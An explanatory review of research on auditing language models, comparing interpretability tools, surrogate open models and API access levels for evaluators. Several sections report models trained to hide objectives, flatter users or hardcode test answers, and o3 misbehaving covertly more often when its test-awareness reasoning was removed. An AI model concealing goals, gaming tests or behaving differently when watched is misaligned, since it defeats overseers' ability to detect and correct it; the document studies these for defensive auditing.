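New information doesn't always make predictions more accurate, though. Suppose the chance of a yes is 70% before the auditor uses the tool, and either 60% or 90% afterwards. The auditor has learned something but will predict yes either way, so accuracy stays the same.

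The theorem doesn't quite describe the experiment because it is about the best possible predictors. GPT-5.1 isn't one, since the voting program did better with the same ten examples. A tool could help GPT-5.1 by more than the theorem's limit just by pointing out a pattern it had missed in the examples.

The theorem also concerns adding a tool to an explanation, but in the main experiment GPT-5.1 received only one or the other. The results show that a truthful explanation was more useful than relevance patching, but not whether having both would have been more useful than the explanation alone.

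In a later experiment, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the predictions. The best version combined relevance patching with the model's stated reasons. It reached 82.7% on car-purchase models without explanations, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Nobody reported the same comparison for models with truthful explanations.

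### Reading the task and reading the decision

To find out why relevance patching helped when most tools didn't, Zhong and colleagues used 80 car-purchase models and turned each tool's output into a score for each of the five two-valued fields. They measured how much of the variation in these scores came from the field's identity, its value, and whether the model's rule used it. Only the third concerns the decision, since the first two describe the task.

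| Tool | Which field | Further share from its value | Further share from its role in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gave some field names higher scores than others almost regardless of the rule. One model bought any used car. For a used BMW, relevance patching gave condition the highest score of the ten fields, 7.85, and colour the lowest, 0.91. The sparse autoencoder's active features had descriptions such as "car brands and models" and "describing condition". A feature like the second would be active for a used car even if the model decided by price, so it doesn't show that the model decided by condition.

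Part of the difference comes from how the tools work. Gradients and relevance patching start from the margin between yes and no and work backwards, so their scores depend on the decision by design. The logit lens shows what a layer represents, whether or not the decision depends on it.

The comparison also disadvantages sparse autoencoders, because the researchers counted a feature towards a field only if its English description mentioned that field. This rule excluded features that affected the decision but were poorly described. The low figures may therefore be due as much to the descriptions as to the features themselves.

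### Limits of the benchmark

In a recap of *Pando*, one of its authors trusts the negative results more than the positive ones. Each field in the test corresponds to a few words in the prompt, which suits gradients, but the factors behind a real decision may not be so neatly separated. This is a good reason to be cautious about relevance patching. The negative results have a weakness too. To save money and keep the comparison fair, the researchers used sparse autoencoders and transcoders fitted to the original Gemma, not to the retrained copies. The results therefore apply to off-the-shelf tools, and tools fitted to each copy might do better.

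The models are also small and their rules short. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the car-purchase models and found that some rules are shorter than they look. The answers at the ends of the branches were random, so a check can lead to the same answer either way. Half of the depth-2 trees and two of the 20 depth-3 trees in the sample depended on just one field.

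Having a language model use the tools adds noise. Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching test five times on one model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. GPT-5.1 never found the full rule, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averages over hundreds of models reduce this noise, but a single run is weak evidence about a single model.

Training the models on such a narrow task also damaged them. Wang and colleagues found that the models trained without explanations lost about 14% of the original Gemma's score for general chat. Asking a model to explain itself looks less useful in these tests than it would be with an ordinary chatbot, because these models had nearly lost the ability to do it.

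A more important limit is that the auditor can't choose which cars to ask about, so the benchmark compares internal tools with passive observation, not with behavioural counterfactuals. Someone with text access could take one car and change one field at a time. Trying the other value of each two-valued field, and the lowest and highest value of each number, takes 15 queries, which is enough to identify the field used by a rule of depth 1. Zhong and colleagues used a similar method to establish which fields mattered to each model, changing a field's value 10,000 times while keeping the others fixed.

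It also scores only predictions, so it can't distinguish a model that checks the car's condition from one that has memorised a table of answers.

### Audits with and without internals

In an audit, the auditor can choose what to ask. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this, then had four teams look for the hidden objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effects of access and skill, and the organisers can't repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

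Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run many times with different tools. They gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained all the copies further not to confess. The auditor could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the behaviour was right.

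It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools all worked through text, and each used a helper model to write many varied prompts. One had the target continue plain text without the usual chat format (58.0%), another had the target write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third used prefill (51.6%).

Internal tools did less well, and their value depended on how the model had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The worst tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, brought the overall rate down to 22.3%. It often made models claim misbehaviour they didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads.

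One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance prompted the auditor to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but in 15 with each of two text tools.

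Another model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the auditor find this. A text tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs.

These results don't show that text is better than internals in general, because the tools were not compared on equal terms. One objection in the recap of *Pando* is that the sparse autoencoder's output came from a fixed set of 50 prompts, while a text-based tool had a much larger budget. The recap's example of a large budget is Petri, an automated auditor, which scored 30.9%, worse than chat alone. But the objection does apply to the three best tools. Without the helper model, the same text methods scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat. Their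 advantage came from the variety of prompts, which the tools that read activations never had.

An auditor can also fail to use the evidence a tool provides, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features for competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. They saw the gap with text evidence as well, when the auditor read a description of a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic and mistook the behaviour for flattery.

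### Biased medical advice

Wang and colleagues ran an audit that added internal tools to text access. They trained 163 copies of Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions, each with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers, questioned the model further and described any bias it found. A judge model scored the description from 1 to 5.

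Each of three internal tools helped the auditor find the racial bias. With one model, the auditor at first reported only that the advice was clinically unsound. A Jacobian lens then showed "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor identified underdosing, which raised the score from 3.44 to 4.44.

The tools didn't help with the age bias, and the honesty tool lowered the average score by 0.21. The honesty tool made one model mention lithium, a drug that was not in the case. The auditor spent a whole run on the theory that the model overprescribed lithium and never tested the effect of age.

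Much of the racial bias was already visible in the models' written reasoning, which cited the patient's race in 79% of the cases where they chose the biased answer, but cited age in only 9%. The internal tools thus helped most with race, where reading the chain of thought would also have helped, and failed with age, where the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias and an auditor would need the tools most. With text access alone, the auditor also used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns. Some of the gain on race may therefore be the elicitation confounder again, since a more persistent questioner might have found the same bias.

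### Behaviour that nobody planted

All of these models had been specially trained to have something to hide. Karvonen and colleagues instead tested tools for reading a model's internals on unexpected behaviour they had found in ordinary models by editing prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming the parameters "max" and "min", and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in English.

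None of the three tools made predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output nearly always mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But the English descriptions stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

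Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they leave traces that are out of place. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active as the model begins its reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. When an ordinary model gets a function wrong because of its parameter names, the cause is in the prompt, where it is hard to tell apart from everything else.

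This fits the results from *Pando*, where tools that showed what the model represented also did poorly. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradients or relevance patching, the two methods that had helped there. It isn't obvious how those methods would apply to an output such as a comedy that turns into a story of psychological decline, which has no single yes-or-no margin to work back from. The researchers also ruled out activation patching, reasoning that changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict.

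Anyone who can send prompts can run these edits and see the result, so predicting it has little practical use. Karvonen and colleagues intend the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model acted on an unspoken suspicion that it was being evaluated. They see the failure as a bad sign for those harder cases, but it may not carry over completely, because a suspicion that the prompt doesn't mention could stand out in the activations much as a secret word does.

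## Using an open model to explain a closed one

Nobody outside OpenAI can patch GPT-4o's activations or train a sparse autoencoder on them without the company's help. Many researchers study an open model instead and hope that their findings carry over. The open model then serves as a surrogate for the closed one. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Outsiders can't examine the closed model's internals.
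2. An open model gives similar answers.
3. Similar answers indicate similar reasons.
4. Therefore the open model's mechanism explains the closed model's answers.

The first premise is true of most commercial models unless their owners agree to run tests for outsiders, and anyone can check the second by asking both models the same questions. The argument is weak where it assumes that similar answers indicate similar reasons. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models work differently inside. It cites evidence that the same feature of the input can even count for an answer in one such model and against it in another.

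Some methods assume, without testing it, that an explanation from an open model also holds for a closed one. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer each question once. They then hid parts of the question from a smaller open model, Qwen-8B, and measured how this changed the probability it gave to GPT-4o mini's answer. On 50 questions, the words with the largest effect on Qwen matched hand-labelled influential words better than those chosen by a method that queries GPT-4o mini itself (an F1 score of 0.51 against 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match). But the labels record which words a person thinks should matter, so this comparison tests plausibility. Picov and Goru didn't compare Qwen's scores with the effect of removing the same words from GPT-4o mini's own prompt.

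### Measuring agreement between models

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), all at Meta, made that kind of comparison on eleven models from four families. They could read the internals of five, four Qwen models and one Llama. The other six, which they reached through an interface, were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three large Llama models that they treated as closed although the weights are public.

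Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages. The models answered in one word, without a chain of thought. For each question, the log-odds are the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false", which equals the difference between the two logits. The researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the log-odds fell.

Suppose a passage describes a bridge and the question is whether cyclists can cross it. In this invented example, Qwen's log-odds start at 5 and GPT-4o's at 9.

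| Deleted sentence | Fall in Qwen's log-odds | Fall in GPT-4o's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| It carries eight lanes of traffic. | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Cyclists use a path on its western side. | 6.0 | 12.0 |

Both models answer "true", and both answers depend mainly on the sentence about cyclists. Chlenski and colleagues call the degree to which measurements on one model predict those on another "surrogate fidelity", and measure it in four ways:

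- Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds across all the questions.
- Attribution fidelity compares the effects of deleting each part of the prompt.
- Representation fidelity compares internal signals, such as attention patterns.
- Cross-level fidelity compares an internal signal in the surrogate with the effects of deletions in the other model.

Each fidelity score is an r², or squared correlation. It is 1 if a straight line converts one model's numbers exactly into the other's, and 0 if a straight line doesn't help predict them. Scale doesn't affect the score, so GPT-4o's larger numbers in the table wouldn't lower it. Prediction and attribution fidelity require only log-probabilities. Cross-level fidelity also requires the surrogate's internals, and representation fidelity requires the internals of both models.

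### The size and direction of an internal change

A deletion can change a model's activations a great deal without changing its answer. Let *z* be the final activations, from which the model computes its logits. Each token has a fixed vector *u*, and its logit is the dot product z·u. The log-odds are therefore

ℓ = z·u_true − z·u_false = z·v, where v = u_true − u_false

Moving the activations along *v* favours "true", and moving them the opposite way favours "false". If deleting a sentence turns z into z′, the log-odds fall by

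Δℓ = (z − z′)·v = ‖z − z′‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and *v*. Suppose *v* has length 1. A change of 10 units at right angles to *v* has no effect on the log-odds, because the cosine of 90° is 0. A change of only 2 units straight along *v* moves them by 2, and so does a change of 4 units at 60°.

In the open models, the cosine peaked at around 0.4 and was usually near zero, so most of the internal change made no difference to the choice between "true" and "false". Two models' activations can therefore move by similar amounts after the same deletion while their answers shift differently. We can get Δℓ from log-probabilities, but not how much of it comes from the size of the internal change and how much from its direction.

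### Agreement on BoolQ

The figures are medians over pairs of models. Comparisons of attention with attention, and of activations with activations, cover only open models. The last row uses an open model's attention to predict the deletion effects of other models, both open and closed.

| What the researchers compared | r² |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
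| Effects of deleting a word | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Size of the change in activations | 0.843 |
| Direction of the change, relative to *v* | 0.201 |
| One model's attention with another's deletion effects | 0.002 |

Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern the access-validity inversion. Attention patterns require internal access and are very similar across models, but they indicate almost nothing about the direction in which a sentence shifts another model's answer. Deleting the sentence measures that shift directly and requires only log-probabilities.

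The 0.451 reflects real but partial agreement. Repeat runs were consistent enough that every pair would have reached at least 0.913 if noise were the only source of disagreement. When the researchers shuffled the effects among sentences with the same role and position in prompts that had received the same answers, r² was still 0.175, mostly because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the models do respond to some of the same content. Noise doesn't explain the drop in agreement for single words either, because the drop was about as large between open models, whose results were identical on every run.

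The gap between 0.904 and 0.002 makes the inversion look larger than it is, however. Attention scores can't be negative, while a deletion can push the log-odds either way, so attention had little chance of predicting the direction. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored direction, average attention accounted for 20% of the variation in the size of another model's deletion effects across the whole prompt, and 14% among passage sentences. The size of the change in activations accounted for 43% among passage sentences but only 11% across the whole prompt, because deleting an instruction changes the activations a lot but barely affects the answer. An open model's internals therefore give some indication of which sentences matter to another model's answer.

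### When both models are right

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is also hard to interpret, as Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge. Prediction fidelity pools questions whose answer is "true" with those whose answer is "false", so two models can score highly just by giving the same answers. Suppose one model gives log-odds of 6, 7 and 8 on three true statements and −8, −7 and −6 on three false ones, while another gives 8, 7 and 6, then −6, −7 and −8. The r² is 0.95, even though the models rank the statements in opposite orders within each group. Deletion effects don't have this problem, because each is a difference between two log-odds for the same question.

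Separating the questions by their right answer changes the picture:

| Questions | Predictions | Sentence deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models correctly answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models correctly answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap narrows for "true", disappears for "false" and reverses on questions that both models got right. Selecting those questions restricts the range of the models' log-odds, which tends to lower the correlation between their predictions, so the reversal doesn't mean that models share reasons more than answers.

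An early abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for applying findings to a closed model. A later abstract keeps only "insufficient", which is easier to defend given these figures. Agreement on predictions is still a good guide to choosing a surrogate, because its rank correlation with agreement on deletions was 0.94 across the 55 pairs. But even a fairly good surrogate can leave much of the closed model's behaviour unexplained. When agreement on deletions is 0.451, the two models share less than half of the variation in their deletion effects.

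Agreement also depends on the task and the edit. On WinoGrande, which asks which of two nouns fills a blank, the medians were only 0.224 for predictions and 0.152 for deletions. On a difficult test of logical inference, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, had a prediction fidelity of 0.84. Yet when the researchers rewrote the instructions in the prompt, the shifts in the two models' log-odds were only weakly correlated, with an r² below 0.1.

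### Qwen in place of GPT-4o

Averages hide large differences between questions, so Chlenski and colleagues examined when Qwen 2.5-14B could stand in for GPT-4o. For each question, they deleted the passage's sentences one at a time and measured how much each deletion weakened Qwen's own answer. Qwen's support is the largest of these effects, and calculating it requires nothing from GPT-4o. In the bridge example, the support is 6.0.

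Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence on 82% of the third of questions with the highest support, compared with 47% of the rest. Picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o on 29% of the high-support questions, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched on 63%. Much of Qwen's success, but not all of it, may therefore come from finding the sentence on the right topic.

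On high-support questions, Qwen matched each of the six models behind interfaces between 76% and 86% of the time. Those models matched each other about 78% of the time on the same questions, so Qwen was roughly as good a stand-in for one of them as another would have been. Unlike high support, high confidence in Qwen did not come with a higher match rate. Its top sentence typically matched 57% of the time on the third of questions where it was most confident and 61% on the others.

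Support worked mainly for questions that Qwen answered "true", which made up more than four-fifths of the high-support group. A single sentence often states that something is true, but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which deleting a sentence can't reveal. On high-support questions that Qwen answered "false", the match rate was only 53% to 68%, depending on the other model.

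Qwen was also a poor guide to mistakes it didn't share. When another model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even with high support. When both gave the same wrong answer, they matched 66% to 80% of the time. An auditor investigating an error would therefore need a surrogate that makes the same error.

The case shows that an open model can often identify the sentence that matters most to a closed model's answer when that answer depends heavily on one sentence. This is evidence about input influence in a classification task; the researchers didn't compare circuits or patch activations. Open-ended text would need a different measure because it has no fixed pair of answers to compare.

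### A more favourable result

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, had much more success explaining GPT-4o with open models. They removed random parts of each input 1,000 times and fitted a simple linear model to the changes in output. This linear model was the explanation, and they scored it by how often it predicted GPT-4o's answer to altered inputs. Explanations built from Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B were more than 90% as accurate as those built from GPT-4o itself, and using open models cut the cost by up to 88%.

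Predicting an answer is easier than predicting the size of each effect. If 85% of alterations left GPT-4o's answer unchanged, an explanation that always predicted the original answer would be right 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues also recommend using a surrogate only if it passes a test on a sample of the task, and only for inputs where it gives the same answer as the closed model. Accuracy depends heavily on the surrogate. When the task was classifying the sentiment of sentences, explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers 89% of the time, but those from the 0.5B version did so only 26% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

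This standard suits the researchers' goal of improving prompts. After poisoned examples pushed GPT-4o's accuracy on sentiment below 80%, they used explanations to decide which examples to remove. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with an open model's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% when they removed examples at random. They could check the improvement on GPT-4o itself, so it didn't matter whether the two models shared a mechanism.

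### From shared influences to shared mechanisms

Two models can respond identically to every deletion and still use different mechanisms, just as an adder and a lookup table can produce the same outputs. To find out how often mechanisms carry over from one model to another, researchers have to compare models whose internals they can inspect.

One reason for optimism is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their activations converge on a shared representation of the world. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that most of the apparent overall convergence between vision and language models disappears once the similarity scores are calibrated. The remaining convergence is local, meaning that inputs close together in one model tend to be close together in another.

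Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the activations of 16 open models on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Pairs of models were slightly more similar when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first detect whether the answer would be right, and 0.274 in the layers after that. This suggests that models encode a question in similar ways but diverge as they produce an answer. Mathematics was a partial exception, as models were more similar on problems that most of them solved, perhaps because few methods of arithmetic work. However, networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so these scores are weak evidence about reasoning.

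In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer circuits from small models to larger ones in the same family. They scored each component of the small model by its importance to a task, then trained a map from those scores to the components of the larger model. To test a transferred circuit, they patched clean activations into a corrupted run of the larger model, only in the components the map ranked highest.

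On multiple-choice questions, a circuit transferred from Llama 3 1B to 3B achieved 103% of the score of a circuit found by analyzing the larger model directly. Transfers to the 8B model achieved only 45% to 50%, and those between Qwen models 28% to 33%. The 3B percentage is high because direct analysis scored only 0.47 on that model, compared with 1.02 on the 8B model, while transferred circuits scored about 0.5 in all three Llama cases. Training the map also requires overwriting activations in the larger model, so the method can't be used without access to that model's internals.

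Mechanisms can differ even between models of similar ability or variants of one task. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model represents code structure in early layers and a Qwen model does so in late layers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one variant of a task also worked on another. The circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, and in one direction for another 86.

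Validating a surrogate by deletions also requires the closed model's log-probabilities, and anyone who has those can measure the closed model's deletion effects directly. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models don't return log-probabilities. A validated surrogate can still save queries, as it did for Liu and colleagues, and researchers can use its mechanism to choose edits to try on the closed model. If an edit doesn't have the predicted effect, that is evidence that the closed model works differently. A successful prediction is weaker evidence that it works the same way.

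## The access that deployed models and their evaluators have

Ye and colleagues say their measure, NLDD, can be applied to any model with logit access. When a company runs a model on its own servers, that access depends on what the company returns through its API, the interface other software uses to send prompts and receive replies. NLDD needs two log-probabilities for each measurement and a way to insert corrupted reasoning that the model will treat as its own. OpenAI provides neither the log-probabilities nor a way to insert such reasoning to customers of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

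### Log-probabilities in current models

Customers choose how much a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers, using a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI tells developers in its guide *Using GPT-6* to remove log-probabilities from any request whose effort isn't "none". OpenAI's reference page for Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists levels from "low" to "max" but no "none", so Astra returns no log-probabilities. Neither does the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Three other models have a "none" setting, and the guide implies that they can return log-probabilities when a customer uses it.

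| Model | Log-probabilities | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Optional |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Some, with reasoning off | Optional |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | Researchers couldn't write its opening |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The likeliest few tokens | Can answer without it |
| gpt-oss-20b (open weights) | Every token | Researchers can read it, edit it and cut it short |

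The log-probability entries for Claude and Gemini come from Chlenski and colleagues. Han and colleagues couldn't write the start of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, whose interfaces may differ.

OpenAI's customers can't edit the hidden reasoning either. The model can reuse reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, and if the customer's software stores the conversation itself, it has to send that reasoning back. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* explains that the API supplies the reasoning in encrypted form, so the software can only return it unchanged. Astra also doesn't support OpenAI's older Completions interface, which continued whatever text a customer supplied. A researcher can still put corrupted reasoning in an earlier message, but the model may treat it as someone else's, as GPT-5.1 did in Han and colleagues' test.

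### Conflicting reports about GPT-5

Customers obtained log-probabilities from some GPT-5 models in 2026, although Chlenski and colleagues write that the GPT-5 family returns none. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token. Only GPT-5.1 also returned alternatives, up to the five that the contributor requested, while the others gave a server error for any request for two or more. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Other GPT-5 models returned an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

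Chlenski and colleagues' statement therefore seems right for the original GPT-5 models but too broad for GPT-5.1 and later models with reasoning off. This behaviour was patchy, but the GPT-6 guide now states it as a rule.

The chosen token's log-probability isn't enough to calculate a margin, which also requires the log-probability of the strongest competitor. A researcher could repeat the question until both the right answer and the strongest wrong one had come up. If the wrong one has a probability of 5%, this takes about 20 attempts. One contributor believed that OpenAI had limited sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 98% of the probability. If so, a rarer answer might never come up.

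### What changes when reasoning is off

Switching off GPT-6.1 Terra's reasoning makes its log-probabilities available. A researcher could then ask Terra to work step by step in its visible reply and measure how much each step matters. This would be a fair test of the visible steps, but it wouldn't show whether Terra is faithful in its hidden reasoning at the default setting, "medium", which many customers will be using.

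Without log-probabilities, a researcher has to run a prompt repeatedly and count the answers. Detecting a fall in an answer's frequency from 95% to 93% takes about 1,100 runs with each version of the prompt. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a run with 500 of each costs 3 cents and the comparison costs about $66. OpenAI's batch service halves the price. A researcher can afford this for one edit to one question, but not for every sentence of a thousand prompts.

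The claim that NLDD works with logit access alone therefore has limited practical importance, because most models that give researchers every logit have public weights, and anyone with the weights can also use white-box methods. Needing only logits saves work on those models. It allows an otherwise impossible test only on models that return scores but keep their internals private, and OpenAI's most capable models don't return scores.

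### Why companies withhold scores

OpenAI's guide doesn't explain the restriction, but one likely reason is that scores reveal how a model is built. A model computes the logits for its whole vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 tokens, from a single list of a few thousand activations. So the logits can't all vary independently, and how they vary together across many prompts can reveal the list's length. Charnock and colleagues cite work that used log-probabilities to reverse-engineer such details. They warn that access to activations and gradients could expose more, possibly including some of the weights.

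A company reveals less by returning only the top few log-probabilities. NLDD needs only two, so the risk of revealing too much is a stronger reason to withhold the full list than to withhold every log-probability.

### The bare model and the product

Even a researcher with full access to a model may get results that don't hold for the product built on it. Suppose a company adds a hidden instruction to explain sums the way schools teach them, and this causes the model to write about carrying the 1. A researcher who patched the model's activations without that instruction would be studying a different prompt from the one the product uses.

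Filters can have a similar effect. While GPT-5.6 is writing, OpenAI runs classifiers that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology and can pause or block a reply. If a filter blocks the reply to an edited prompt but not the reply to the original, the output has changed for a reason outside the model. Requests for "gpt-5.6" also go to whichever model OpenAI assigns to that name, currently GPT-5.6 Sol, so a score published under that name could become out of date without any visible change.

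GPT-5.6 also reuses its earlier reasoning by default. If a researcher asks for 36 + 59 and then for 36 + 58 in the same conversation, hidden reasoning from the first question may affect the second answer. Researchers should therefore test each version of a prompt in a new conversation.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends testing through the ordinary interface because its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. This is a real advantage, since the results include the effects of filters and instructions. But the guarantee is too strong if the model can tell that it's being tested or the company changes the product the following week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those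 conditions change. For a faithfulness test, these would include the model version, the reasoning effort and any filters.

Researchers with enough access can make the same edits to the bare model and the product. If the results differ, the surrounding system is probably the cause. Charnock and colleagues list switching off the filters on prompts and replies among their access methods, and this would allow the comparison.

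### Are black-box audits enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that testing only a model's inputs and outputs isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape what they find. Auditors also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A company that knows the tests in advance can correct its model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues note that Google told the EU in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

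*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* responded later that year by calling black-box access the necessary minimum. Black-box access works for any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. They differ mainly over who has to justify the level of access. Under the later paper's proposal, auditors would work out when they need more.

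Later experiments only partly support Casper and colleagues. Internal access allows tests that text-based tests can't replace, but in AuditBench the tools that most helped an automated auditor all worked through text.

A better argument for deeper access comes from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed sentences in which the model reasoned that it was being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such sentences in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that the written reasoning influenced the model's behaviour. The experiment didn't require access to activations, but it did require editing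 the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's customers can't do.

Apollo Research also cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. If those tools are right, someone who reads only the chain of thought will miss most of the cases. Šekrst and Geld's objection applies here too, so some of the 6.5% may be false alarms.

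### "Appropriate" access in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, information about them and time to test them. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose an access level for each of the three meanings the Code allows for "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

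| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

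The match between levels and standards is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the levels also matter for faithfulness. AL1 can include the raw chain of thought, which is enough to check whether a model discloses a hint. AL2 adds log-probabilities and lets evaluators view activations, but patching them requires AL3. Prefill isn't on their list of access methods at any level, so an access agreement should mention it by name. Otherwise, an evaluator could have AL2 access and still be unable to measure NLDD or repeat the o3 experiment.

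Evaluators also have limited time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. A week may be enough for tests with planted hints, which need only prompts and a judge, but it leaves little time to train a sparse autoencoder or check an attribution graph.

Apollo Research wants regulators to count access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and activations as state-of-the-art. It notes that the Code already lists activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's own evaluators. It argues that outside evaluators should get the same access unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

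### Evaluators inside the companies

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of leading models mostly had black-box access. This has begun to change. Companies gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies later approved which non-public information METR could publish.

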